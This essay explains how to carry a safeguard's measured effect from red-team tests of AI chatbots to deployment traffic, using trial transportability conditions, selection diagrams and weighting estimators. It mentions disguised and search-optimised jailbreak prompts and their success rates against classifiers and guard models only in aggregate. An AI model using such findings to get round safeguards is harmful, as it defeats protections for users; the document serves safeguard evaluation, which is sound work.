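# From red-team tests to real users: the causal conditions for carrying over a safeguard's measured effect

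## What does a red-team test of a safeguard estimate, and for which population?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what harmful output it will produce. Testers, or programs working for them, write prompts that ask a chatbot for things its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, and they often word these requests to get past the system's defences. Developers also use red-teaming to measure those defences. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to a system to prevent harmful output, such as a classifier that blocks some requests or extra training that teaches the model to refuse them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that a judge (a person or another model) scores as having produced harmful output. If the rate is 50% without the safeguard and 24% with it, the safeguard has roughly halved the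 share of test attacks that succeed.

The developer also wants to know how much harm the safeguard prevents among the system's users, whose prompts differ from the red team's. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it built the evaluation around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

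Medicine has the same difficulty. Patients who enrol in a randomised trial differ from the patients doctors later treat, and a drug may do more for one group than the other. Statisticians have developed generalisability and transportability methods for carrying a trial's result over to a new group of patients. To use these methods on safeguards, one has to describe a red-team test as a trial.

### The test as a trial

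The unit is a prompt with its context, as a patient is the unit in medicine. The context consists of the earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and any attached files. The treatment is the safeguard, on or off. The outcome Y is 1 if the judge scores the output as harmful and 0 if not. Each prompt has two potential outcomes, Y^1 with the safeguard on and Y^0 with it off, and Y^0 − Y^1 is the harm that the safeguard prevents on that prompt.

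In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody sees both potential outcomes for the same patient. Trialists therefore assign the treatment at random and compare the two groups' average outcomes. A prompt tester, however, can send the same prompt to the system twice, once with the safeguard and once without. Several runs of each are better, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A competent test can therefore usually show whether the safeguard worked on the test prompts.

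The test does need both arms, one with the safeguard and one without. A count of refusals with the safeguard on includes the model's own refusals as well as the safeguard's, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows for a guardrail, a filter that stands in front of a model. In one setting the guardrail accounted for 28 refusals and the model behind it for 34. In another, where the evaluation gave the guardrail different text to read, the guardrail accounted for 98 and the model for 1. Those 98 blocks can't be counted as 98 harms prevented, because the model might have refused many of the same prompts without the guardrail, and for each of those Y^0 was already 0.

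Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a model with and without their safeguard, a pair of classifiers trained from written rules to check the model's inputs and outputs. On jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's defences) held out from training, the system refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without. They measured the increase in refusals on a different population, the production traffic of Anthropic's Claude.ai, where it was 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also used separate populations to evaluate the successor system. They report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and judge protection by more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Both papers therefore measure protection on attackers' prompts and refusals on users' prompts, and neither figure measures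 the safeguard's benefit among users.

Trial notation keeps the two populations apart. Write S = 1 for prompts in the test and S = 0 for prompts in the target population, meaning the prompts, with their context, that the system meets in deployment. Write X for the covariates, the recorded features of a prompt and its context, such as its topic, its language or whether it disguises its purpose. There are then two average effects:

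- in the test, E[Y^0 − Y^1 | S = 1];
- in the target population, E[Y^0 − Y^1 | S = 0].

The average effect in a trial can differ from the average effect in the target population when the size of the effect depends on a covariate (an effect modifier) whose distribution differs between the two populations. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) remark in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* that people often assume the two averages are equal. In the tutorial's usual setting, the analyst has covariates, treatment and outcome for trial participants, but only covariates for everyone else. Similarly, a developer with usage logs can see what users ask, but has not run their requests with the safeguard off and scored the results.

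Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list three conditions that must all hold for a study's average effect to differ from the target population's when the setting, the treatment and the measurement of outcomes are the same in both. Some units must be more likely than others to enter the study, the effect must vary between units, and a unit's chance of entering must be correlated with the size of its effect. In medicine this correlation is usually an unintended result of recruitment, but red-teamers create it deliberately because they look for the prompts that break the system.

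### What an attack success rate is an estimate of

The S = 1 population is less definite than the notation suggests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it is meaningful to compare two attack success rates, and they start from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are beyond dispute as a description of the study. Concluding that the new treatment is superior requires an inference about a wider population of patients, with the two percentages used as estimates of that population's unobserved survival rates.

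An attack success rate, they argue, has the same standing. The quantity behind it, which they call the attack success probability, has no definition until somebody specifies a threat model. Theirs has three components: success criteria s, which settle what responses count as undesirable for a given request; a goal distribution D, which gives the probability of each harmful request; and conditions C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. In the simplest case, with one unaltered request and one response, the quantity is

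α = P[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where L(P) is the system's response to the request P. The judge stands in for s, and the list of test prompts stands in for D.

If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected measured attack success rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of error, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same problem can arise when comparing a system with its safeguard on and off. If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by TPR − FPR, which makes it somewhat too small. If the error rates differ between arms, the measured effect can be too large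 or too small.

The number of attempts matters as much. Some studies count an attack as successful if any one of several hundred responses is harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 160 undisguised requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for single attempts. A developer must therefore decide whether the target population is single prompts or users who keep trying.

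Some test prompts do not belong to any population of harmful requests. The same earlier study had ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. On a close reading, one would clearly violate it if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Even when the prompts are truly harmful, their proportions need a basis. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast a goal distribution D made up of the harmful prompts that occur in real use with a D that reflects the "rather arbitrary heuristics" of whoever compiled the dataset. A rate measured over the second D describes only that dataset, not how often the system misbehaves in real use, which is what a rate over the first D measures.

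They compare systems, attack methods and categories of risk, but their argument applies at least as strongly to a safeguard. Running both arms on the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but it does not specify a D, and the result has no meaning for deployment until someone does. This matters all the more because, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the sampling protocol can change a measured harm rate without any change to the model. Developers' current practice leaves room for doubt about D. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses to challenging requests "drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". Any single rate over such a pool depends on how much of it came from each source.

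### A worked example

Consider an example with invented figures, in which harmful requests either state their purpose plainly or disguise it. Plain requests produce harmful output 10% of the time without the safeguard and 1% with it. Disguised requests produce harmful output 60% of the time without the safeguard and 30% with it. The red team wants to stress the system, so 20% of its test requests are plain and 80% are disguised. The target population is all harmful requests in deployment, of which 95% are plain and 5% are disguised.

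| | Share of test | Share of target | Harm, safeguard off | Harm, safeguard on | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 20% | 95% | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| Disguised requests | 80% | 5% | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% |
| **Average in the test** | | | 50% | 24.2% | 25.8 points | 52% |
| **Average in the target** | | | 12.5% | 2.45% | 10.05 points | 80% |

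Each average weights the harm rates for the two kinds of request by their shares. In the test, average harm is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% without the safeguard and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.2% with it. In the target population, it is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5% without the safeguard and 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45% with it, provided that each kind of request has the same harm rates in deployment as in the test.

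The safeguard's absolute effect shrinks from 25.8 points in the test to 10.05 in deployment, while the relative reduction in harm grows from 52% to 80%. The safeguard removes more points of harm from disguised requests, because there is more harm to remove, but it removes a larger fraction of the harm from plain ones. The kind of request is therefore an effect modifier on both scales, in opposite directions, so whether the test overstates the safeguard's effect in deployment depends on the scale used.

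The developer also cannot apply the test's absolute effect or its relative reduction directly to users. For example, among 10,000 harmful requests in deployment, 1,250 would produce harm without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 1,005 of these. The test's absolute effect of 25.8 points would predict 2,580 harms prevented, more than the 1,250 that would occur without the safeguard. The test's relative reduction would predict about 645, which is too few.

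The absolute effect also depends on the target population. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request and the rest never lead to harm, the effect over all traffic is about 0.01 percentage points, though the relative reduction is still 80%.

In this example, only the mix of requests differs between the two populations. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of X changes but outcomes given X stay the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, contrasts it with concept drift, where outcomes given X change as well, for instance because the developer has updated the model. Reweighting the test results can recover the deployment figure under covariate shift, but not under concept drift.

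Real safeguards show effect modification at least as strong as in the table. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using the same 100 harmful goals in several wordings. A guard model, which classifies prompts and responses, cut attack success by 71 points (from 0.74 to 0.03) on prompts optimised by a search program, but by only 7 points (from 0.07 to 0.00) on plain ones. The search ran again against the guard model, so the prompts in the two arms were not identical. The 71-point drop therefore measures the effect on an attacker who adapts, rather than the average of Y^0 − Y^1 over a fixed list. Another of the seven, a filter that looks for improbable text, allows a comparison on fixed prompts. It cut attack success from 0.32 to 0.00 on one class of attack prompts and left it at 0.07 on plain requests, so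 it would have looked perfect or useless depending on which of the two a test used.

### Generalisability and transportability

Trial statisticians use the terms generalisability and transportability for carrying an effect from one population to another, but they disagree about how the two differ. Degtiar and Rose speak of generalisability when the study population is a subset of the target population, and of transportability when it lies at least partly outside. Dahabreh and colleagues use generalisability when everyone in the target population would have been eligible for the trial, and transportability when the target includes people who would not have been. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) bases the distinction on study design, using generalisability when the trial is nested inside the target population and transportability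 when its participants come from elsewhere.

If a developer samples harmful requests from its own logs and tests the safeguard on them, the problem is generalisability under all of these definitions, provided the test's rules exclude nothing that users send. If staff write the prompts instead, the test population comes from outside the traffic, and the problem is transportability under both Degtiar and Rose's definition and the design-based one. Under the eligibility definition, the classification depends on the test's rules. If they admit only single messages in English, for example, they exclude a user's long conversation in Thai, and the problem is again transportability.

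*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, treats the two concepts as a continuum in practice because study and target populations usually overlap in part. The choice of term also makes little difference to the calculation, and Dahabreh and colleagues use the same methods for both. Their definition is still useful for red-teaming because a developer who applies it has to write down which users' prompts the test's rules would have excluded.

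## Which conditions let a measured effect carry over to another population?

In the worked example, reweighting the test results gave the right figure for deployment because plain requests had the same harm rates in both populations, and so did disguised ones. This was true by assumption, but a developer with real data has to argue for it. The tutorial by Dahabreh and colleagues lists five conditions that are together enough to make the calculation valid. In these conditions, A is the arm in which a prompt runs, with A = 1 when the safeguard is on and A = 0 when it is off, and a stands for either value.

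1. *Consistency.* The observed result of a prompt in arm a is its potential outcome for that arm: if A = a, then Y = Y^a. The safeguard in the test must therefore be the one that users will meet, and a prompt must not get a different result merely because it is part of a test.
2. *Exchangeability between arms.* Among test prompts with the same covariates, those that run in arm a have the same average potential outcome for that arm as the whole group: E[Y^a | X, S = 1, A = a] = E[Y^a | X, S = 1]. The tester must not, for instance, save the harder prompts for the arm with the safeguard.
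3. *Positivity of treatment.* Every kind of test prompt has some chance of running in each arm: Pr[A = a | X = x, S = 1] > 0 for every x in the test.
4. *Exchangeability over S.* Given X, test prompts and target prompts have the same average potential outcomes: E[Y^a | X, S = 1] = E[Y^a | X, S = 0]. If X records only whether a request is plain or disguised, a red-teamer's disguised requests must succeed as often, in either arm, as users' disguised requests would.
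5. *Positivity of participation.* Every kind of prompt in the target population has some chance of being in the test: Pr[S = 1 | X = x] > 0 for every x that occurs among target prompts. If some users write in Thai and language is one of the covariates, the test needs prompts in Thai.

### The proof

The developer wants E[Y^a | S = 0], the average harm in the target population if every prompt there ran in arm a. No outcomes from that population are available, so the proof rewrites the quantity until it contains only test outcomes and target covariates. E[Y^a | S = 0]

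- = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 0] | S = 0 ], because the average over a population equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their sizes. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it needs none of the five conditions.
- = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 1] | S = 0 ], by exchangeability over S, which lets test prompts stand in for target prompts with the same X. Positivity of participation ensures that the test population contains such prompts.
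- = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ], by exchangeability between arms, which lets the prompts in arm a stand in for all test prompts with the same X. Positivity of treatment ensures that arm a contains some.
- = E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ], by consistency, which replaces the potential outcome with the observed one.

The inner average in the last line is a harm rate from the test, such as the 10% for plain requests without the safeguard. The outer average weights each rate by that request type's share of the target population, which was 95% for plain requests. Doing this for both arms and subtracting gives the safeguard's effect in deployment.

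The proof allows the test to differ from the traffic. Disguised requests may make up 80% of a test and 5% of the traffic, so long as X records the disguise and prompts with the same X behave alike on average in both places. Kaur sets a stricter condition, counting test inputs that represent the deployment distribution among the minimum requirements for predicting deployment behaviour.

### What running each prompt twice secures

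In a drug trial, random assignment makes the arms exchangeable and ensures positivity, meaning that every kind of patient can receive either treatment, but chance can still put sicker patients in one arm. A prompt test can avoid this imbalance by running the same prompts in both arms. The arms then cannot differ in X or in any unrecorded feature of the prompts, and every kind of prompt in the test appears in both. This requires one extra set of runs, and the developer has to keep the model, its settings and the prompts the same in both arms.

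The advantage disappears in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the safeguard blocks the request. The user may rephrase it, give up or start a new chat. Without the safeguard, the same user would have read an answer and perhaps asked a follow-up question. Because the safeguard changes what the user writes next, the developer cannot take a logged conversation, switch the safeguard on and replay the user's later turns. Those turns respond to replies that the safeguard might have prevented. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a conversation's history is not enough to identify the process behind a user's next message, which may also depend on the interface and the user's workflow.

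The developer can recover both conditions by treating the whole conversation as the unit and randomly assigning it to an arm before the first message. This makes the test an ordinary trial again, in which each conversation happens only once and shows only one of its potential outcomes. X may then include only what was on record before the first reply. It must exclude the number of attempts a user makes, for example, because the safeguard changes that number. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) discusses a similar medical variable, a disease marker on the causal path from treatment to outcome. The right weights come from the distribution the marker would have if everyone in the target population received the treatment. Weighting by the marker's ordinary distribution in that population gives the wrong answer. A developer's logs from before a safeguard's launch give the wrong distribution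 for the same reason, since they show how often users retry when nothing blocks them.

*Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the formula for treatments that continue over time, with covariates recorded at baseline and again after each period of treatment. The baseline covariates take their distribution from the target population, but the later ones keep the distribution they had among trial participants with the same history. In a conversation, the later covariates are the user's later messages, so using the formula would mean assuming that users are as persistent as testers with the same history. That is a poor assumption for most users, because a tester's job is to keep trying after a refusal.

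### Consistency, exchangeability and positivity

For single prompts, then, the argument depends on consistency, exchangeability over S and positivity of participation, none of which the second run secures.

Consistency requires the treatment to have only one version, or versions that all work equally well. Dahabreh and colleagues describe how this could fail in a trial of obesity surgery. Trials often recruit only hospitals that perform many such operations, where results seem to be better, while surgeons with all levels of experience treat patients outside the trial. Likewise, a classifier becomes a different treatment once a product team raises its blocking threshold. Degtiar and Rose note that multiple versions are not a problem if the study and the target population contain them in the same proportions.

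Consistency also rules out interference, where one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. A job-training programme may raise participants' incomes in a small trial but raise them less when everyone is trained, because the supply of trained workers has grown. Similarly, if a safeguard covers all users, those it blocks could share ways round it, which a small test would not reveal.

Taking part in a study must not affect the outcome either. Dahabreh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave hospital patients a placebo for sleep and randomised only whether the researchers asked for informed consent. Patients who were not asked reported a better effect. By contrast, they also describe a trial of letters reminding a firm's employees about vaccination. The employees did not know about the trial, and the researchers took the outcomes from routine records, so participation could hardly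 have affected the results. A red-team test resembles this trial only if the model receives each prompt exactly as it would receive a user's message.

Exchangeability over S is the most demanding of the three conditions. According to Degtiar and Rose, a study can satisfy it either by drawing its sample at random from the target population or by measuring every effect modifier that differs between the sample and that population. Red-teamers do not draw their prompts at random, so a developer who relies on those prompts has to measure the effect modifiers.

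The developer cannot check the result from test outcomes and target covariates alone, because neither includes an outcome from the target population. Return to the worked example, and suppose that with the safeguard on, plain requests in deployment produced harmful output 5% of the time instead of the 1% seen in the test. The test results and the usage logs would look exactly as before, and the formula would still give 2.45% average harm and an 80% reduction. The true figures would be 6.25% and 50%. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, write the gap between the two populations as

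u(a, X) = E[Y^a | X, S = 1] − E[Y^a | X, S = 0],

and show that the formula's error in arm a is the average of u(a, X) over the target population. Here u is −4 points for plain requests and zero for disguised ones, and 95% of −4 is the 3.8 points by which the formula understates the harm.

More data can show that the condition fails, but cannot prove that it holds. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) considers several trials of the same treatments. If the conditions hold for every trial, all the trials must show the same effect among participants with the same X, so unequal effects mean that a condition fails for at least one trial. A developer could compare two red teams this way, but the teams might agree with each other and both differ from users. Outcomes from the target population are more informative. *Extending inferences from randomized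 participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) recommends comparing the transported effect with an observational analysis of all eligible patients, if treatment and outcome data also exist for those who declined to join the trial.

The same 2017 paper also calls positivity of participation untestable, but the 2019 paper on bias functions calls it testable in principle, which seems closer to the truth for a safeguard. A developer who records three features of each prompt can check whether every combination that occurs in the logs also appears in the test. With thirty features, most combinations will be missing from a test of ordinary size, and the developer cannot easily tell whether they were impossible or just rare.

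Each covariate that the developer adds to X makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. If X were the complete input, including every word of the prompt and its context, exchangeability would hold almost by definition, because the same system gives identical inputs the same average result whoever wrote them. But positivity would fail, because hardly any user's prompt appears word for word in a test. If X were empty, positivity would hold trivially, but exchangeability would require the test average to equal the deployment average already. A usable X is therefore a coarse description of the prompt that still captures the features that affect how the model and the safeguard respond.

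Some covariates cannot be in X because they separate the two populations completely. Degtiar and Rose give the example of carrying a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics. No patient in the trial attended a community clinic, so the analyst must leave out the type of facility and assume that it makes no difference once the other covariates are equal. For a red-team test, the equivalent covariate is whether a professional tester wrote the prompt.

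### Sufficient but not all necessary

The five conditions identify the average harm in each arm separately. A developer who wants only the difference between the arms can assume less. In their proof for several trials, Dahabreh and colleagues replace exchangeability over S with the weaker condition that test and target units with the same X have the same average effect, and the rest of the argument still holds. X then needs to include only the effect modifiers that differ between the populations, and can omit covariates that merely predict harm. Suppose the safeguard cuts the harm rate from 10% to 1% for requests in English, and from 20% to 11% for requests in Thai. Language predicts harm, but the effect is 9 percentage points in both languages, so the developer can leave language out of X.

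This relief will seldom apply to safeguards. In the example, requests in Thai produce 10 points more harm than requests in English, and the safeguard catches none of the extra harm. A filter that caught 90% of harmful outputs in either language would remove 9 points in English and 18 in Thai. With such a filter, anything that predicts harm without the safeguard also modifies the filter's effect in points. In their tutorial, Dahabreh and colleagues advise analysts to include as many predictors of the outcome as they can, since analysts rarely know which ones modify the effect. That advice seems even sounder for safeguards than for drugs.

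Participation can also affect the outcome without biasing the estimated effect. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, show that if taking part in a trial shifts the outcome by the same amount in both arms, the shift cancels when one arm's average is subtracted from the other's. The usual formula then still gives the treatment's effect under ordinary care, though it no longer gives the average outcome in either arm. For example, a model might be more cautious in tests, with harm rates of 10% without the safeguard and 1% with it, compared with 13% and 4% in deployment. The safeguard's effect would be 9 percentage points in both settings. This pattern is not especially likely, because a model that refuses more requests of its own accord during a test leaves less harm for the safeguard to prevent, which shrinks the measured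 effect.

### Selection diagrams

Exchangeability over S is an equation between averages, and few people can judge directly whether it is true. They may find it easier to say what causes harmful output and which of those causes differ between red-teamers and users. Pearl and Bareinboim show how to use this causal knowledge to judge whether the equation holds. They start with a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. They then add selection nodes, each of which points to a variable whose mechanism, or whose unobserved causes, may differ between the two populations. The result is called a selection diagram. Its strongest assumptions are the missing arrows, because a variable without a selection node is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations. An analyst has to make some of these assumptions, because nothing can be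 carried over from the study if every variable has a selection node.

X must separate the selection nodes from the outcome. To check this, we delete any arrows that point to the treatment, since the tester sets the treatment, and trace every path from a selection node to the outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is closed if it passes through a variable in X and at least one of the path's arrows leads out of that variable. A path is also closed if two of its arrows meet head to head, unless X includes the variable where they meet or one of that variable's effects. If every path is closed, the safeguard does not influence X, and the covariates still overlap, the effect carries over by the same formula that the five conditions give.

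In the simplest diagram where transport works, the populations differ only in the kinds of request they contain:

selection node → kind of request → harmful output ← safeguard

In the worked example, the only path from the selection node to harmful output passes through the kind of request, and recording that covariate blocks it. Pearl and Bareinboim's first example has the same structure. An analyst who has recorded everyone's age wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older.

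Transport fails when the populations differ in something that nobody recorded. Suppose they differ in the skill of the people who write the requests, and the developer has recorded only the length of each request:

selection node → writer's skill → harmful output ← safeguard

writer's skill → length of request

Length has no effect of its own here, but skilled writers tend to write longer requests. The path from the selection node through skill to harmful output does not pass through length, so recording length cannot block it.

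Reweighting a test result by request length can still badly overstate the effect in deployment, as an example with invented figures shows. The safeguard removes 20 points of harm from skilled writers' requests and 5 from other people's. Skilled writers produce half of the test requests but only 10% of those in deployment, so the average effect is 12.5 points in the test and 6.5 in deployment. In both populations, 80% of skilled writers' requests are long, against 20% of everyone else's. Within the test, the effect is 17 points for long requests and 8 for short ones. Long requests make up 26% of deployment requests, so reweighting by length gives 0.26 × 17 + 0.74 × 8, or about 10.3 points. This is still much higher than 6.5 because skilled writers account for 80% of the long requests in the test but only 31% of those in deployment.

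Suppose instead that skilled writers produce half of the requests in deployment, as in testing, but that users write more briefly than testers, so long requests again make up 26% of the target population. The selection node now points to length instead of skill. Its only path to harmful output meets the arrow from skill head to head at length, so the path is closed as long as the developer leaves length out of X. The unadjusted test result of 12.5 points is correct for deployment, and reweighting by length gives the wrong answer, again 10.3. The test results and logs are identical in the two cases, but the true effect is 6.5 points in the first and 12.5 in the second. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same argument with language skills as a stand-in for age, and conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

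Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses selection diagrams to study when a benchmark result holds in a new setting. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) addresses the same question for steering vectors (changes to a model's internal activity that alter its behaviour) and states that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools.

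The diagrams have limits that matter for red-teaming. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that they do not represent the effects of intervening on participation, so they cannot handle outcomes that change because a unit is in a study. Pearl and Bareinboim consider in their paper only differences that arise naturally between populations, not those that arise because people drew two samples by different criteria. The difference between a red team's prompts and users' prompts is partly of the second kind, since somebody chose the test prompts.

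## How is the deployment effect calculated when the conditions hold?

When the five conditions hold, the average harm among target prompts in arm a equals E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ]. The developer must estimate this quantity from a limited number of prompts, and can do so by modeling the outcomes, reweighting the test prompts, or combining the two.

In the running example, the developer runs each of 1,000 test prompts, 200 plain and 800 disguised, once with the safeguard and once without. Without it, 20 plain and 480 disguised prompts produce harmful output, and with it, 2 plain and 240 disguised prompts do. The developer also draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from its logs and finds that 950 are plain and 50 disguised. It has no outcomes for these requests.

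### Outcome modelling

The developer first uses the test to predict how often each kind of prompt leads to harm, and then averages the predictions over the logged prompts. Write g_a(X) for the predicted harm rate in arm a and n₀ for the number of logged prompts. The estimate is

(1/n₀) × Σ g_a(X), where the sum runs over the logged prompts.

With only two kinds of prompt, the prediction is the harm rate in the test, and the estimates are again 12.5% without the safeguard and 2.45% with it.

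Real prompts differ in many more ways, so in practice g_a is a regression or machine-learning model. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend fitting a separate model in each arm so that the treatment's effect can vary with every covariate. The main danger is extrapolation. A regression returns a prediction even for a prompt unlike any in the test, but that prediction depends on the shape of the regression and hardly at all on data.

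*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) contains a simple version of this calculation. For each category of harm, such as self-harm or violence, the calculation multiplies the share of benchmark requests that a model does not refuse by the category's prevalence in real use. This is outcome modelling with the harm category as the only covariate. It gives the right answer only if the model refuses benchmark requests and real requests in the same category equally often. In the running example, this X would be too coarse, because a plain request and a disguised request for the same thing belong to the same category.

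### Inverse-odds weighting

Weighting needs no model of the outcomes. It changes how much each test prompt counts, so that the test as a whole has the target's mix of covariates. Plain requests make up 20% of the test and 95% of the target, so each one should count 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times. Each disguised request should count 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 times. In general the weight is the odds that a prompt with the given covariates comes from the target population and not from the test:

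w(X) = Pr[S = 0 | X] / Pr[S = 1 | X].

If the developer pools its 1,000 test prompts with the 1,000 logged ones, the pool contains 950 plain requests from the logs and 200 from the test, so the odds that a plain request came from the logs are again 4.75. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*, derived weights from such odds for carrying a trial's result to a specific target population.

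The tutorial by Dahabreh and colleagues also divides the weight by the probability that a trial participant received treatment a. In a trial that assigns half its patients to each arm, this doubles every weight to make up for the half whose outcome under that treatment is unobserved. When every prompt runs in both arms, no outcomes are missing, so this division is unnecessary.

The raw weighting estimate is

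(1/n₀) × Σ w(X) × Y, where the sum runs over the test prompts in arm a.

Without the safeguard, this gives (20 × 4.75 + 480 × 0.0625)/1,000 = 12.5%. With it, the result is (2 × 4.75 + 240 × 0.0625)/1,000 = 2.45%. Outcome modelling gives the same results.

The normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of n₀. Here the weights add up to 1,000, so normalising changes nothing, but it matters when the weights come from an imperfect model. Suppose the model gives plain requests a weight of 6. The weights then add up to 1,250, and the estimate for the arm without the safeguard is 15% with raw weights and 12% with normalised ones. If every test prompt had produced harmful output, the raw estimate would be 125%, whereas a normalised estimate always stays between 0% and 100%. Dahabreh and colleagues advise against using raw weights at all. They also suggest checking that the sum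 of the weights divided by the number of target units is close to 1. A value such as 1.25 indicates a bad model or a positivity problem.

With many covariates, the developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell test prompts from logged ones and converting its predicted probabilities into odds. A very accurate classifier is a problem, however. Testers may share a style, say in punctuation or length, that doesn't affect whether a prompt succeeds. The classifier will use that style to separate the two groups and will give enormous weights to the few test prompts that happen to look like users' prompts. Dahabreh and colleagues warn that a strong predictor of participation that does not affect the outcome makes weighting estimates more variable without making them more valid. A developer who samples the test prompts from its own logs with known probabilities avoids this problem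 because it doesn't have to estimate the weights.

### Effective sample size

Reweighting a test makes it less informative. The usual measure of the loss, which the textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab gives for AI evaluations, is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of prompts. In the running example, n_eff is 1,000² / (200 × 4.75² + 800 × 0.0625²) = 1,000,000 / 4,515.6, or about 221. Most of the test's cost came from its 800 disguised prompts, which now carry 5% of the weight. A harm rate of 12.5% has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point with 1,000 equally weighted prompts and about 2.2 points with 221.

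The estimate for the arm with the safeguard is more fragile than one would expect from the figure of 221. It is 2.45%, which includes two harmful outputs from plain requests that contribute 0.475 points each. With one more such output, the estimate would rise to 2.93%, and with none it would fall to 1.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard error-bar formulas, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The argument is even stronger here because most of the weight falls on plain requests, which produced only two harmful outputs.

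The problem is worse when a red team writes very few plain requests. If only five of the 1,000 test prompts had been plain, each would have a weight of 190, the effective sample size would be between 5 and 6, and a single harmful output among the five would add 19 points to the estimate. Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit the damage, but Dahabreh and colleagues point out that capping also changes the population that the estimate describes. With a cap of 2 on the weights in the original example, the normalised estimate of the harm rate without the safeguard is 15.6%, which is correct for a population with 89% plain requests and 11% disguised ones but not for the population the developer asked about.

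A large effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five language model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. One of their methods reweighted logged responses from one configuration to predict how another would score. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the method ranked only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, about the same as guessing. The logs rarely contained the kind of response that the other configurations tended to give. Their weights apply to responses rather than prompts, but in both cases the effective sample size is calculated only from the units in the sample. A test that omits a kind of prompt can therefore still have an effective sample size equal to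 its full size.

### The doubly robust combination

Outcome modelling fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the weights are wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both models and is right in large samples if either one is right. It starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the target, and then adds a correction from the test, where the developer can see how far the predictions were off:

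(1/n₀) × [ Σ g_a(X) over logged prompts + Σ w(X) × (Y − g_a(X)) over test prompts ].

Suppose the outcome model for the arm without the safeguard is useless and predicts 50% for every prompt. The first part of the formula then gives 50%. In the test, plain requests produced harm 40 percentage points less often than predicted, and disguised requests 10 points more often. The correction is (200 × 4.75 × (−0.4) + 800 × 0.0625 × 0.1)/1,000 = (−380 + 5)/1,000, or −37.5 points. Adding this to 50% gives the correct estimate of 12.5%.

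Now suppose the outcome model is right, with 10% for plain requests and 60% for disguised ones, but the weights are useless, with every prompt given a weight of 1. The first part gives 12.5%. The model's errors in the test average zero within each type of request, so the correction is zero whatever the two weights are, and the estimate is again 12.5%.

If both models are useless in these ways, the estimate is no longer protected against their errors. The prediction is 50% and the correction is (200 × (−0.4) + 800 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0, so the estimate is 50%, the same as the unadjusted harm rate in the test.

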